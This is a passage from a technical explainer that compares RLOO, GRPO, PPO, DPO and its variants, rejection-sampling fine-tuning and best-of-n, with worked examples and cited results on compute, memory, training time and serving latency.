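| Answer | Score | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | PPO (prediction 0.5) | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2 | Imitates | +1.50 | +1.67 | +1.51 |
| Adequate | 1 | Discards | +0.50 | +0.33 | +0.30 |
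| Vague | 0 | Discards | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.90 |
| Vague | 0 | Discards | −0.50 | −1.00 | −0.90 |

Like PPO, RLOO and GRPO train on fresh samples, apply a KL penalty and make poor answers less likely. They also make better use of the samples by learning from every answer. In experiments by Ahmadian and colleagues with learned reward models, RLOO with two answers per prompt matched or beat rejection-sampling fine-tuning with four.

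Without a value model, though, a group of answers with equal scores provides no training signal. If all four answers are vague, every RLOO and GRPO advantage is zero, while PPO still gives each answer an advantage of −0.5. With verifiable rewards, this happens whenever the sampled answers to a problem are all correct or all wrong.

Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, two answers scoring 1.00 and 1.01 in a group of two get advantages of −1 and +1, as if they had scored 0 and 10. With a learned reward model, a gap of 0.01 may be noise. With a verifier, the division gives rare successes more weight. One correct answer in a group of 64 gets an advantage of 7.9, while each correct answer in a group that is half right gets 1.

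Both methods also give every token in an answer the same advantage. If a solution has nine correct steps and one error that makes the final answer wrong, they make all ten steps less likely. PPO can single out the error if its value model predicts a lower reward after that step.

### Where PPO is still used

Shan, Zhong and colleagues report in *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) that PPO-style methods have become less popular because accurate value models are difficult and compute-intensive to train. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with verifiable rewards, changing only how they estimated the advantages. Across six benchmarks, RLOO averaged 49.9%, GRPO 50.2% and VC-PPO 50.4%. VC-PPO learned faster at first, but its lead had almost disappeared by the end. Enlarging the value model from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters didn't reliably improve its predictions.

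Replacing the ordinary value model with a language model that reasons in writing about a partial solution before rating its chance of success raised the average to 51.9%. This took about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as standard PPO. A value model can improve the result, but in this test the ordinary kind hardly justified the computation it used.

The case for a value model is stronger for agents, which may take hundreds of steps to complete a task. GRPO can't use an answer until the slowest one in its group has finished, and by then the policy may have changed several times. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, instead sampled one answer per prompt and trained on it as soon as it was complete. This left no other answers to compare it with, so they brought back the value model and GAE, and updated the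 value model twice for every policy update.

They also changed the clipping to ignore every token whose ratio falls outside the allowed range, because very stale tokens can destabilise training. PPO keeps the gradient when a token has moved too far in the wrong direction, as in the last row of the clipping table. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, their 30-billion-parameter model improved from 23.0% to 29.8%, while GRPO with the same treatment of stale tokens reached 27.0%. A simpler version that replaced the value model with a running average of recent rewards did worse on mathematics. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method to train it for agent tasks.

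*Turn-PPO* (2025) adapts PPO to agents by estimating one advantage for each turn of an interaction instead of each token. In its experiments, GRPO benefited from more answers per prompt, while PPO did better with a wider variety of prompts in each batch.

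## How does DPO do without a reward model and without sampling?

DPO trains on answers that people or a judge model have already compared, so the policy generates no new answers during training. Its loss is the reward-model loss from the first section, with the policy's probabilities in place of a reward model's score.

### Deriving the loss

The shared objective has the optimum π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), which turns scores into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues used the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

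r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β ln Z(x)

The first term, the implicit reward, is positive for answers that the optimal policy gives more often than the reference model does. In the earlier example with β = 1, the probabilities of the vague, adequate and clear answers moved from 60%, 30% and 10% to 28%, 38% and 34%. The implicit rewards are therefore −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding ln Z (0.77) to each gives the original scores of 0, 1 and 2.

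No one can compute Z(x) for a real model, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two scores. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β ln Z(x), and subtraction removes it. DPO then puts the policy in training, π, in the place of π*:

g = β ln(π(A | x) / π₀(A | x)) − β ln(π(B | x) / π₀(B | x))

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^−g))

A is the preferred answer and B is the other. The calculation needs four numbers, which are the log-probabilities of A and B under the policy and under the reference model.

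### The loss and gradient for one pair

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the preferred answer and −110 to the other. The table shows the loss at the start of training and for three policies that training might produce.

| Policy's log-probabilities (preferred, other) | Change from reference | Gap g | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −120, −110 (start) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
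| −118, −113 | +2, −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| −123, −108 | −3, +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| −125, −140 | −5, −30 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A gradient step moves the policy's weights in the direction

β × weight × (gradient of ln π(A | x) − gradient of ln π(B | x))

which pushes the preferred answer up and the other one down. The weight is 1 − 1/(1 + e^−g), the probability that the implicit rewards give to the wrong order. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly therefore have the most influence, and pairs with a wide gap have almost none. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's text could degenerate if they left the weight out.

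The loss measures how the policy's probabilities have changed from the reference model's, not which answer the policy is more likely to write. In the second row, the implicit rewards are in the right order, but the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the worse answer as the preferred one. In the last row, the loss is lowest even though the preferred answer has become about 150 times less likely than at the start.

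### What the equivalence assumes

DPO and reward-based training have the same optimum if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the policy network can represent π*, the data cover the relevant answers, and training reaches the exact minimum. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model too, so only the other three conditions separate the methods.

For a pair that always gets the same label, the loss keeps falling as the gap g grows, so exact optimisation is impossible and training stops at some finite gap. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that DPO's KL constraint holds only at the optimal solution and does not restrain the policy during training. PPO's KL penalty applies throughout training.

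### Answers that no one has rated

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, proved that the policies reward-based training can produce are a proper subset of those that minimise the DPO loss. To show that they all minimise it, the proof takes any reward model that fits the preference pairs as well as possible, and the policy that is optimal for it. That policy's implicit rewards equal the reward model's scores up to a constant for each prompt, so its DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already the lowest possible.

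DPO can produce a solution that PPO can't. In one example, there are three possible answers, and the dataset holds a single pair, in which A beats B.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A possible DPO solution | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The reference probabilities of A and B are equal and cancel, so if the policy gives them probabilities a and b, the loss is ln(1 + (b/a)^β). The loss is zero whenever b is zero and a is not. The policy can then put the remaining probability anywhere, including 90% on C, which no one has rated. PPO's optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so C stays at zero because its reference probability is zero.

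More labels on the same pair would not solve the problem. If 73% of people prefer A and β = 1, the loss is lowest when A is 2.7 times as likely as B. The model can meet this condition by giving A 73%, B 27% and all other responses 0%, or by giving A 7.3%, B 2.7% and all other responses 90%.

The counter-example depends on a reference probability of exactly zero, which a language model's output layer never produces. Suppose C has a reference probability of one in a million instead. A reward model has no data on C either and may score it too high. If it scores C 1.5 points above A at β = 0.1, or 15 points above at β = 1, the optimal policy also favours C, giving it more than six times the probability of A. Rafailov and colleagues had proved that, under mild assumptions, any set of scores is the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt. The two methods therefore have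 the same possible solutions when the reference model has no zeros and the networks have no limits.

PPO and DPO can still reach different solutions. If PPO's policy starts to generate answer C, the reward model scores it and the KL penalty applies. Once C's probability has risen from one in a million to 1%, the KL penalty is 9.2 nats times β for each occurrence. DPO never samples C, so its loss doesn't directly depend on C's probability.

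A small experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that this matters even when no probability is zero. They trained simple networks on eight prompts with eight possible answers each, and left many pairs of answers out of the data. DPO raised the probability of one unrated answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unrated answers too highly, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

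Raheja and Pochhi summarise a more general theorem by Song and colleagues. DPO is guaranteed to reach the optimal policy only if its data cover the answers of every policy it might learn, while online methods such as PPO need only the optimal policy's answers to be covered.

### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

Full coverage isn't enough either. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so it can't set each answer's probability independently. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then make a model worse, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

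Their example has three answers with true scores of 2, 3 and 1 and a reference model that gives each one a third. The policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising the first answer therefore always lowers the second, which is the best. Suppose almost all the pairs compare the first answer with the third. DPO matches the one-point gap between those two by setting θ = 1/β. With β = 2, the results are as follows:

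| | Answer 1 (score 2) | Answer 2 (score 3) | Answer 3 (score 1) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 |
| DPO, θ = 0.5 | 50.6% | 18.6% | 30.7% | 1.88 |
| Best policy for the shared objective, θ = −0.33 | 23.0% | 44.8% | 32.1% | 2.13 |

Reward-based training finds the last row if its reward model has learned the true scores, because it accounts for the effect of θ on all three answers at once. DPO finds the θ that best fits the comparisons in its training data. If most pairs compared the first answer with the second, DPO would move θ in the right direction.

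A model with billions of parameters is much less constrained than this one, and the example doesn't show how often real training goes wrong. Gopalan and colleagues tested a remedy, AuxDPO, which gives each training answer an adjustable offset to absorb the part of its score that the policy can't express. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The original model scored 25.4%, DPO 27.1% and AuxDPO 39.3%.

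A reward model can have the same weakness. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out which method wins with unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | Reward-based training is at least as good | Either can win |

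In an experiment with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, an existing safety classifier provided the true scores. Reward-based training beat DPO when the policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its layers. DPO did better when the reward model was weakened by training only its last block and output layer.

Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually has a harder task than the reward model. A reward model only has to score the finished answer, but a policy that matches π* must reflect, at every token, how well the reference model would continue from there. Suppose people prefer answers that cite a source. A reward model only needs to detect a citation, but the policy's probability for each first word depends on how often the reference model would go on to cite a source after that word.

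This also affects how much data each method needs. Shi and colleagues studied a two-token task where only k of d features affect the score. They proved that with n pairs, a reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k ln d / n, while DPO's shrinks only in proportion to d / n. If 50 of 10,000 features matter, the numerators are about 460 and 10,000, although the formulas leave out constants. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a reward model ranked answers better than DPO's implicit rewards did when data were scarce.

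An earlier analysis is more favourable to DPO. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) studied linear reward functions and found that if the true scores don't fit the reward model, reward-based training keeps a fixed error however many pairs are used. DPO can reduce the corresponding error by adjusting β. In theory, then, reward-based training has the advantage only where the reward model is good.

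### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

In practice, both answers often lose probability, as in the last row of the first table. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, note that driving the other answer's probability to zero is enough to minimise the loss, whatever happens to the preferred answer.

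That explains why displacement can happen, but not why it does happen when training also pushes the preferred answer up. Razin and colleagues traced the cause to similarity between the two answers. A model computes each token's score, or logit, from an internal representation that all tokens share, so a change made for one pair also changes the scores of other tokens.

Suppose DPO is training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" and can change only one internal feature, h. Raising h by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +2, "No" by −2 and "Never" by −3. DPO raises h because this widens the logit gap between "No" and "Never" by 1. But the change can also make "Yes" the most likely answer. For example, the probability of "No" could fall from 85% to 24% and "Never" from 10% to 1%, while "Yes" rises from 5% to 75%.

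Razin and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt with one-token answers, so long texts or conflicting examples can't explain the result. When "No" was preferred to "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B, a small open model, fell on average from 85% to a low of 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. This didn't happen when they removed the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations. Such pairs are easy to create by accident. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives the example of UltraFeedback, whose pairs come from different language models answering the same prompt. It reports displacement on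 both training and test data.

A falling probability isn't always a fault. In the earlier example with β = 0.25, the optimal policy cuts the adequate answer from 30% to 5.2%, although people prefer it to the vague one, because the clear answer is better still. A long answer is also only one of many possible wordings, and users lose nothing if its probability moves to equally good ones. The risk is greater when few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning, and suggests displacement as a reason.

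### Variants of the loss

The most direct way to stop the preferred answer's probability from falling is to add the ordinary imitation loss on that answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that this largely prevents the fall. But Cho and colleagues calculate that at the common settings of β = 0.1 and equal weight on the two losses, the imitation term pushes the preferred answer's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does, so training moves towards plain supervised fine-tuning. In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues found that filtering out pairs with similar answers worked better than adding the imitation term.

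Another approach changes the penalty from which the loss is derived. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance and derives a condition they must meet to prevent displacement, but doesn't prove that the condition is sufficient. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, reduced displacement in tests and matched DPO on standard benchmarks.

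Two better-known variants address other problems. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) stops the gap from growing without limit by replacing the logarithmic loss with a penalty on the squared distance between g/β and a target of 1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the target is 5 nats. The pair in the second row of the first table meets this target exactly, so IPO would leave its gap unchanged, while DPO would keep widening it. SimPO removes the reference model and compares the average log-probability per token, so an answer's length doesn't directly affect its implicit reward. It also requires the preferred answer to win by a fixed margin. Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) proved in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, if DPO or IPO improves the policy on prompts where the reference model was poor, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on prompts where the reference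 model was already optimal.

Changing the loss may matter less than these arguments suggest. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert says the choice of variant matters far less than the starting model and the data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 variants beat ordinary DPO after correction for multiple tests.

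## How much compute does each method need for training?

For the same set of prompts, PPO and DPO do a similar amount of arithmetic. PPO takes much longer because the policy must generate answers one token at a time, while DPO trains on answers that already exist.

### Models in memory

A frozen model needs memory only for its weights. At 16 bits per weight, a 13-billion-parameter model occupies 26 GB. A model in training also needs memory for a gradient per weight and for the optimiser's state. Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages per weight. *LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which describes Meta's reinforcement-learning system, therefore puts the total at four times the size of the weights, or 104 GB here. Many implementations store part of this at 32 bits, which brings the total to about 208 GB.

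The table uses the lower figure and assumes that the reward and value models are as large as the policy.

| Method | In training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while sampling | None | Policy, reward model | 52 GB |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while training | Policy | None | 104 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 130 GB |
| GRPO | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 156 GB |
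| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 260 GB |

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to calculate the gradients. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so a developer can save memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, storing them and unloading the reference model. PPO and GRPO need 26 GB less if a verifier replaces the reward model.

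An H100, a common GPU for this work, has 80 GB of memory, so even the 13-billion-parameter model must be split across several GPUs. Wu and colleagues report that PPO on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 needs at least 512 H100s, even with an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

### Operations per answer

A forward pass, which computes probabilities or a score, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. A training step adds a backward pass to calculate the gradients, which brings the total to about 6. Generating a token takes the same 2 operations per parameter as reading one.

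| Method | Passes for each answer | Operations per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Generate and score every sample (2 + 2); train on the selected ones (6) | 4 per sample, plus 6 per selected answer |
| DPO | Reference model (2); train policy (6) | 8 |
| GRPO | Generate, reference model, reward model (2 each); train policy (6) | 12 |
| PPO | Generate, reference model, reward model, value model (2 each); train policy and value model (6 each) | 20 |

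Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with both methods on about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Suppose every prompt and every answer has 512 tokens, half the maximum they allowed. One operation per parameter per token, for one answer to each prompt, then comes to

13 × 10⁹ parameters × 1,024 tokens × 61,000 prompts = 8.1 × 10¹⁷ operations

Multiplying this by the number of passes gives the total for each method. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

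| Training run | Operations per parameter per token, for each prompt | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one epoch | 2 answers × 8 = 16 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| DPO, three epochs | 3 × 16 = 48 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Reward model, one epoch | 2 answers × 6 = 12 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| PPO, one epoch | 1 answer × 20 = 20 | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| GRPO, one epoch, four answers per prompt | 4 × 12 = 48 | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round, n = 16 | 16 × 4 + 6 = 70 | 5.7 × 10¹⁹ |

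Ivison and colleagues ran DPO for three epochs, and the reward model and PPO for one epoch each. By this count, DPO needed 3.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, while the reward model and PPO together needed 2.6 × 10¹⁹. The totals for GRPO and rejection sampling are somewhat too high, because a system can process each prompt once and reuse the result for every answer to that prompt.

### Why generation is slow

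To produce one token, a GPU has to read every model weight from memory. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading 26 GB of weights takes about 8 milliseconds. The arithmetic, 26 billion operations, takes only about 0.03 milliseconds. A GPU generating a single answer therefore spends more than 99% of its time waiting for data.

Training avoids this problem because the whole answer is already known. The model processes all 1,024 tokens of the prompt and answer together, so it uses the weights for every token each time it reads them.

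Generating many answers at once is more efficient because the GPUs can read the weights once to produce one token for every answer. With about 300 answers, the arithmetic would take as long as reading the weights. But each unfinished answer also needs a cache of intermediate results for its earlier tokens. For Llama 2 13B, from the model family that Ivison and colleagues used, this cache takes about 0.8 GB per 1,024 tokens. Three hundred answers of that length would need about 250 GB of cache, which the GPUs would also have to read at every step.

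In PPO, each batch of answers also has to wait for the previous update, since it should come from the latest policy. With 64 prompts per batch, 61,000 prompts make about 950 batches. Each batch takes 512 token steps, so the run contains about 490,000 steps that must happen one after another. Extra GPUs can speed up each step but can't run these steps in parallel.

Answers also differ in length. *AREAL* points out that in a system that alternates between generation and training, the update has to wait for the longest answer in the batch, and it presents an asynchronous alternative. GPUs that finish their answers early sit idle during the wait. *APRIL* (2025) puts generation at more than 90% of the running time of reinforcement learning. To shorten the wait, it starts more answers than the batch needs and stops generating once enough have finished.

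### Measured times at 13 billion parameters

Ivison and colleagues report that DPO took 9 hours. For PPO, training the reward model took about 10 hours and training the policy took 3 days on a 256-size pod of TPUv3s, Google's AI processors. In total, PPO took about nine times as long as DPO, although DPO needed more arithmetic by the count above. Generation accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. At peak speed, a pod of that size could perform the 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations of the PPO example in less than half an hour.

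PPO took about nine times as long as DPO, and the difference in compute may be larger. Ivison and colleagues used pods of two sizes, 128 and 256, and don't state which one ran DPO. If DPO ran on the smaller pod and everything else on the larger, PPO used about 18 times as much processor time.

They also tried to speed up PPO by generating answers to more prompts at once, while keeping the number of gradient steps the same:

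| Prompts per batch | Answers per prompt | Training time | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 60 hours | 61.7 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 hours | 61.1 |
| 512 | 2 | 16 hours | 61.1 |
| 256 | 4 | 32 hours | 61.4 |

Dividing the times by the number of batches gives about 230 seconds per batch with 64 prompts and 360 seconds with 512. Eight times as many answers took only 1.6 times as long, as we would expect if reading the weights took most of the time.

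The score fell because the policy takes eight gradient steps on each set of 512 answers, so the later steps use answers written by an earlier version of the policy. The loss of 0.6 points is nearly as large as PPO's average lead over DPO in the same paper, which was 0.7 points. A developer who chooses PPO for its quality could lose most of the benefit by speeding it up in this way.

Training time also depends on software. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that vLLM, a library designed for generation, produced answers from a 7-billion-parameter model 12 times as fast as a popular training library did. The times at 13 billion parameters therefore partly reflect the software of early 2024, and a PPO run today could be considerably faster on the same hardware.

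### Why rejection sampling is easy to run in parallel

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with n = 16 uses the most operations in the example, but it avoids PPO's long chain of dependent steps. Within a round, every answer comes from the same version of the model, so the answers can be generated in parallel. With enough GPUs, a developer could generate all 976,000 answers in the time it takes to generate the longest one. Dong and colleagues used 15 to 18 rounds, so the model's weights changed 15 to 18 times between generation stages, compared with about 950 times in the PPO example.

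*PCL-Reasoner-V1.5* (Lu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the practical advantages of generating all the answers before training. The machines generating them don't need to exchange data or receive new weights. Each one starts a new answer as soon as it finishes the last, so a long answer doesn't hold up the rest. Developers can also store the scored answers and reuse them to test different learning rates or loss functions, whereas PPO needs a new set of answers for each test.

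One study used a variant of rejection-sampling fine-tuning that also lowers the probability of wrong answers to train a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Eight-processor machines, each running its own copy of the model, together generated eight answers to each of 6,068 difficult problems. Another language model checked the answers against the known solutions, and 30,215 answers remained for training after filtering.

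Because all the training answers come from the starting model, Lu and colleagues recommend the approach for models that already perform well.

Semi-online DPO is intermediate between offline and online DPO. The GPUs that generate answers receive new weights only after a set number of training steps, and work independently in between. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested intervals of 5, 10 and 100 steps with an 8-billion-parameter model. They used 32 GPUs for training and, in most experiments, 8 for generation.

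### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous systems generate answers on one group of GPUs while training the policy on another. The generating GPUs don't wait for the next update, so they use slightly old weights. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source libraries for asynchronous training, describes this as the standard design.

Running generation and training at the same time doesn't save time by itself. Suppose generation takes two minutes and training takes one minute when each can use all the GPUs, so running them in turn takes three minutes per batch. If generation instead gets two thirds of the GPUs and training gets one third, each stage takes three minutes, and the system still completes one batch every three minutes.

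The gains come partly from GPUs no longer standing idle until the longest answer is finished. Wu and colleagues also prove that separating generation from training saves time even without this effect, because the generating GPUs no longer have to store gradients and optimiser state. The freed memory can be used to generate more answers at once or to split the model across fewer GPUs.

Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the effect for online DPO. Wu and colleagues tested a policy-gradient method on mathematics. *MOLT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared both modes in an NVIDIA training framework. In each row of the table, both versions used the same number of GPUs.

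| Experiment | Model size | Source of rewards | Speed-up | Quality, synchronous → asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, chatbot | 8 billion | Reward model | 1.6× | 57.2% → 57.2% win rate |
| Noukhovitch and colleagues, school mathematics | 1 billion | Verifier | 1.7× | 52.2% → 52.6% correct |
| Hu and colleagues, mathematics | 1.5 billion | Verifier | 2.4× | 48.9% → 48.8% correct |
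| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 8 billion | Verifier | 2.5× | Similar |
| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | 405 billion | Verifier | 10.7× | Not compared |

The speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. In the 405-billion-parameter test, the synchronous system had to split the model across 64 GPUs for both stages, while the asynchronous system generated answers with 8-bit weights on groups of 8 GPUs. When the asynchronous system used 16-bit weights, the speed-up was 6.3×.

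Asynchronous training saves less time when the synchronous system it replaces is well tuned. *LoongSage* (2026) reports that asynchronous training cut the average step from 581 to 429 seconds, a speed-up of 1.35×. But carrying unfinished answers over to the next step alone made the synchronous system 1.19× as fast. Asynchronous training was only 13–15% faster than that improved version once the run was under way.

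The two groups of GPUs also have to work at a similar pace. In one test by Noukhovitch and colleagues, training took twice as long as generation, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. They used the idle time to generate four answers per prompt instead of two, and trained on the best and the worst. The policy reached the same win rate in just over half the time, but its KL divergence from the reference model was higher.

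### The cost of stale answers

Asynchronous training always uses answers from an earlier policy. Most systems correct for this with the kind of probability ratio that PPO uses, and some discard answers whose old and new probabilities differ too much.

The acceptable amount of staleness depends on the algorithm. Noukhovitch and colleagues varied the number of updates per set of answers from 1 to 64, using a learned reward model. PPO gave the best results with one update and did almost as well with two, but its win rate fell substantially with more. Online DPO tolerated stale answers best and was the only method that still learned reasonably well with 64 updates. Larger policies also tolerated stale answers better than smaller ones.

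Stale answers can also slow training by requiring a lower learning rate. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that the highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between weight transfers. Doubling the interval therefore means roughly halving the learning rate, which can cancel the time saved. A lower rate may only delay training collapse, so a short trial run can't show that a setting is safe.

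*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability to a few answers with very large probability ratios, which dominate the update. Reducing the learning rate whenever this happens kept training on mathematics and reasoning stable, even when the answers were 128 updates old.

Slightly stale answers can be as accurate as fresh ones. In *DORA* (2026), 58.9% of answers from the current policy were correct, compared with 55.6% of those from the previous version, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. More of the stale answers were to hard problems, which need longer answers that are more likely to be unfinished when the weights change. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that stale answers are equally useful for training.

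Asynchronous systems shorten PPO training, but it still takes longer than DPO because the policy has to generate every answer. A 2.4× speed-up would cut the 60-hour PPO run at 13 billion parameters to 25 hours, compared with 9 hours for DPO.

Developers have greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and more than 170% as many for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026. Lambert notes that GPU-hours overstate reinforcement learning's share of the arithmetic because so much of its time goes to sampling.

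### Labels and engineering effort

PPO and DPO can use the same labelled pairs. Ivison and colleagues used the same pairs to train the policy directly in DPO and to train the reward model for PPO. Once the reward model is trained, PPO, GRPO and rejection sampling can also use unlabelled prompts, while DPO needs a labelled pair for each prompt.

DPO is the simplest to implement because it needs only ordinary training software. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds a separate generation stage. PPO and GRPO require software that coordinates generation and training throughout the run and keeps two copies of the policy in sync. Hu and colleagues count about 9,200 lines of reinforcement-learning code in their framework, which they designed to be small, and about 62,000 in verl, another open-source framework.

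## How does each method affect the time and cost of answering a user?

Models trained with PPO, DPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning take the same time to answer a user if they start from the same network and write answers of the same length. Of the methods compared, only best-of-n adds work to every question.

### Where the delay in best-of-n comes from

Best-of-n has to finish the longest of the n answers and score them all before the user can see anything, whereas a system that generates a single answer can show each word as the model writes it.

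Suppose the 13-billion-parameter model from the previous section runs on one H100 with a reward model of the same size. The prompt has 512 tokens, and answers average 512 tokens with a standard deviation of 150. If answer lengths are normally distributed, the longest of 16 answers is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 512 + 1.77 × 150 = 777 tokens.

| | One answer | Best-of-16 |
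|---|---|---|
| Processing the prompt | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Reading the weights, once per token step | 4.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Reading the caches of earlier tokens | 0.1 s | 1.5 s |
| Scoring | None | 0.9 s |
| **Complete answer** | **4.1 s** | **8.4 s** |
| **First word on screen** | **0.03 s** | **8.4 s** |

These estimates assume that the GPU processes prompts and scores answers at half its peak speed, and they leave out network and software delays. Best-of-16 generates 16 times as many tokens but takes only about twice as long, because each time the GPU reads the weights, it produces a token for every answer. Almost half of the extra delay comes from waiting for the longest answer. The system can avoid most of the scoring delay by scoring each answer as soon as it is complete.

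The last row matters most to someone reading the answer. The model writes about 125 tokens per second, much faster than people read, so a user who reads a single answer as it is written hardly waits. With best-of-16, the user sees an empty screen for eight seconds. A program that needs the complete answer before it can continue doesn't benefit from receiving the first words early, so best-of-16 only doubles its wait.

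### Delay for one user, cost for the service

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, write that n has little effect on latency because the system can generate and score the answers in parallel. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, note that best-of-n divides throughput by n even with parallel sampling. Both can be true because latency is how long one user waits, while throughput is how many questions the hardware can answer per hour.

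The additional answers use idle capacity when a GPU has only one user, but they take the place of other users' answers when it is busy. In the example, the policy's weights leave 54 GB of the H100's memory free. A prompt and answer of 1,024 tokens need about 0.8 GB of cache, so the GPU can serve about 67 users at once with single answers. Best-of-16 also needs 26 GB for the reward model. The remaining 28 GB holds 35 answers, enough for two users at 16 answers each. Storing each prompt's cache once instead of 16 times raises this to four users.

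Latency also rises when the hardware can't generate all the answers at once. Sun and colleagues could generate at most 120 answers at a time on one H100 with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Best-of-480 therefore needed either four GPUs or four successive batches on one GPU, and running the batches took four times as long.

Heavy use also creates queues. A service that uses 5% of its capacity to give single answers would use 80% with best-of-16, not counting scoring. A service that starts at 10% would need 160% of its capacity, so its queue would grow until traffic fell.

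### Longer answers after training

A trained model can also take longer to answer if it has learned to write more. Gui and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on answers ranked by a learned reward model. The DPO and IPO models that beat the reference model in about 85% of comparisons wrote answers nearly twice as long.

Generation time grows roughly in proportion to length. In the 13-billion-parameter example, an answer of 1,024 tokens takes 8.2 seconds, almost as long as best-of-16. But the user can start reading the longer answer immediately, and the service generates twice as many tokens, compared with 16 times as many for best-of-16.

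Training can also shorten answers. Sun and colleagues note that the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B tends to write shorter answers than the base model. A fair latency test therefore measures time per answer, because time per token doesn't account for differences in length.

### When training becomes cheaper than best-of-16

The operation counts from the previous section give a rough break-even point. Generating an answer takes 2 operations per parameter per token, and so does scoring it. Best-of-16 therefore needs 16 × (2 + 2) = 64 for each question, which is 62 more than a trained model that generates one answer. One epoch of PPO takes 20 for each of 61,000 training prompts. Both methods need a reward model, so the cost of training it cancels out:

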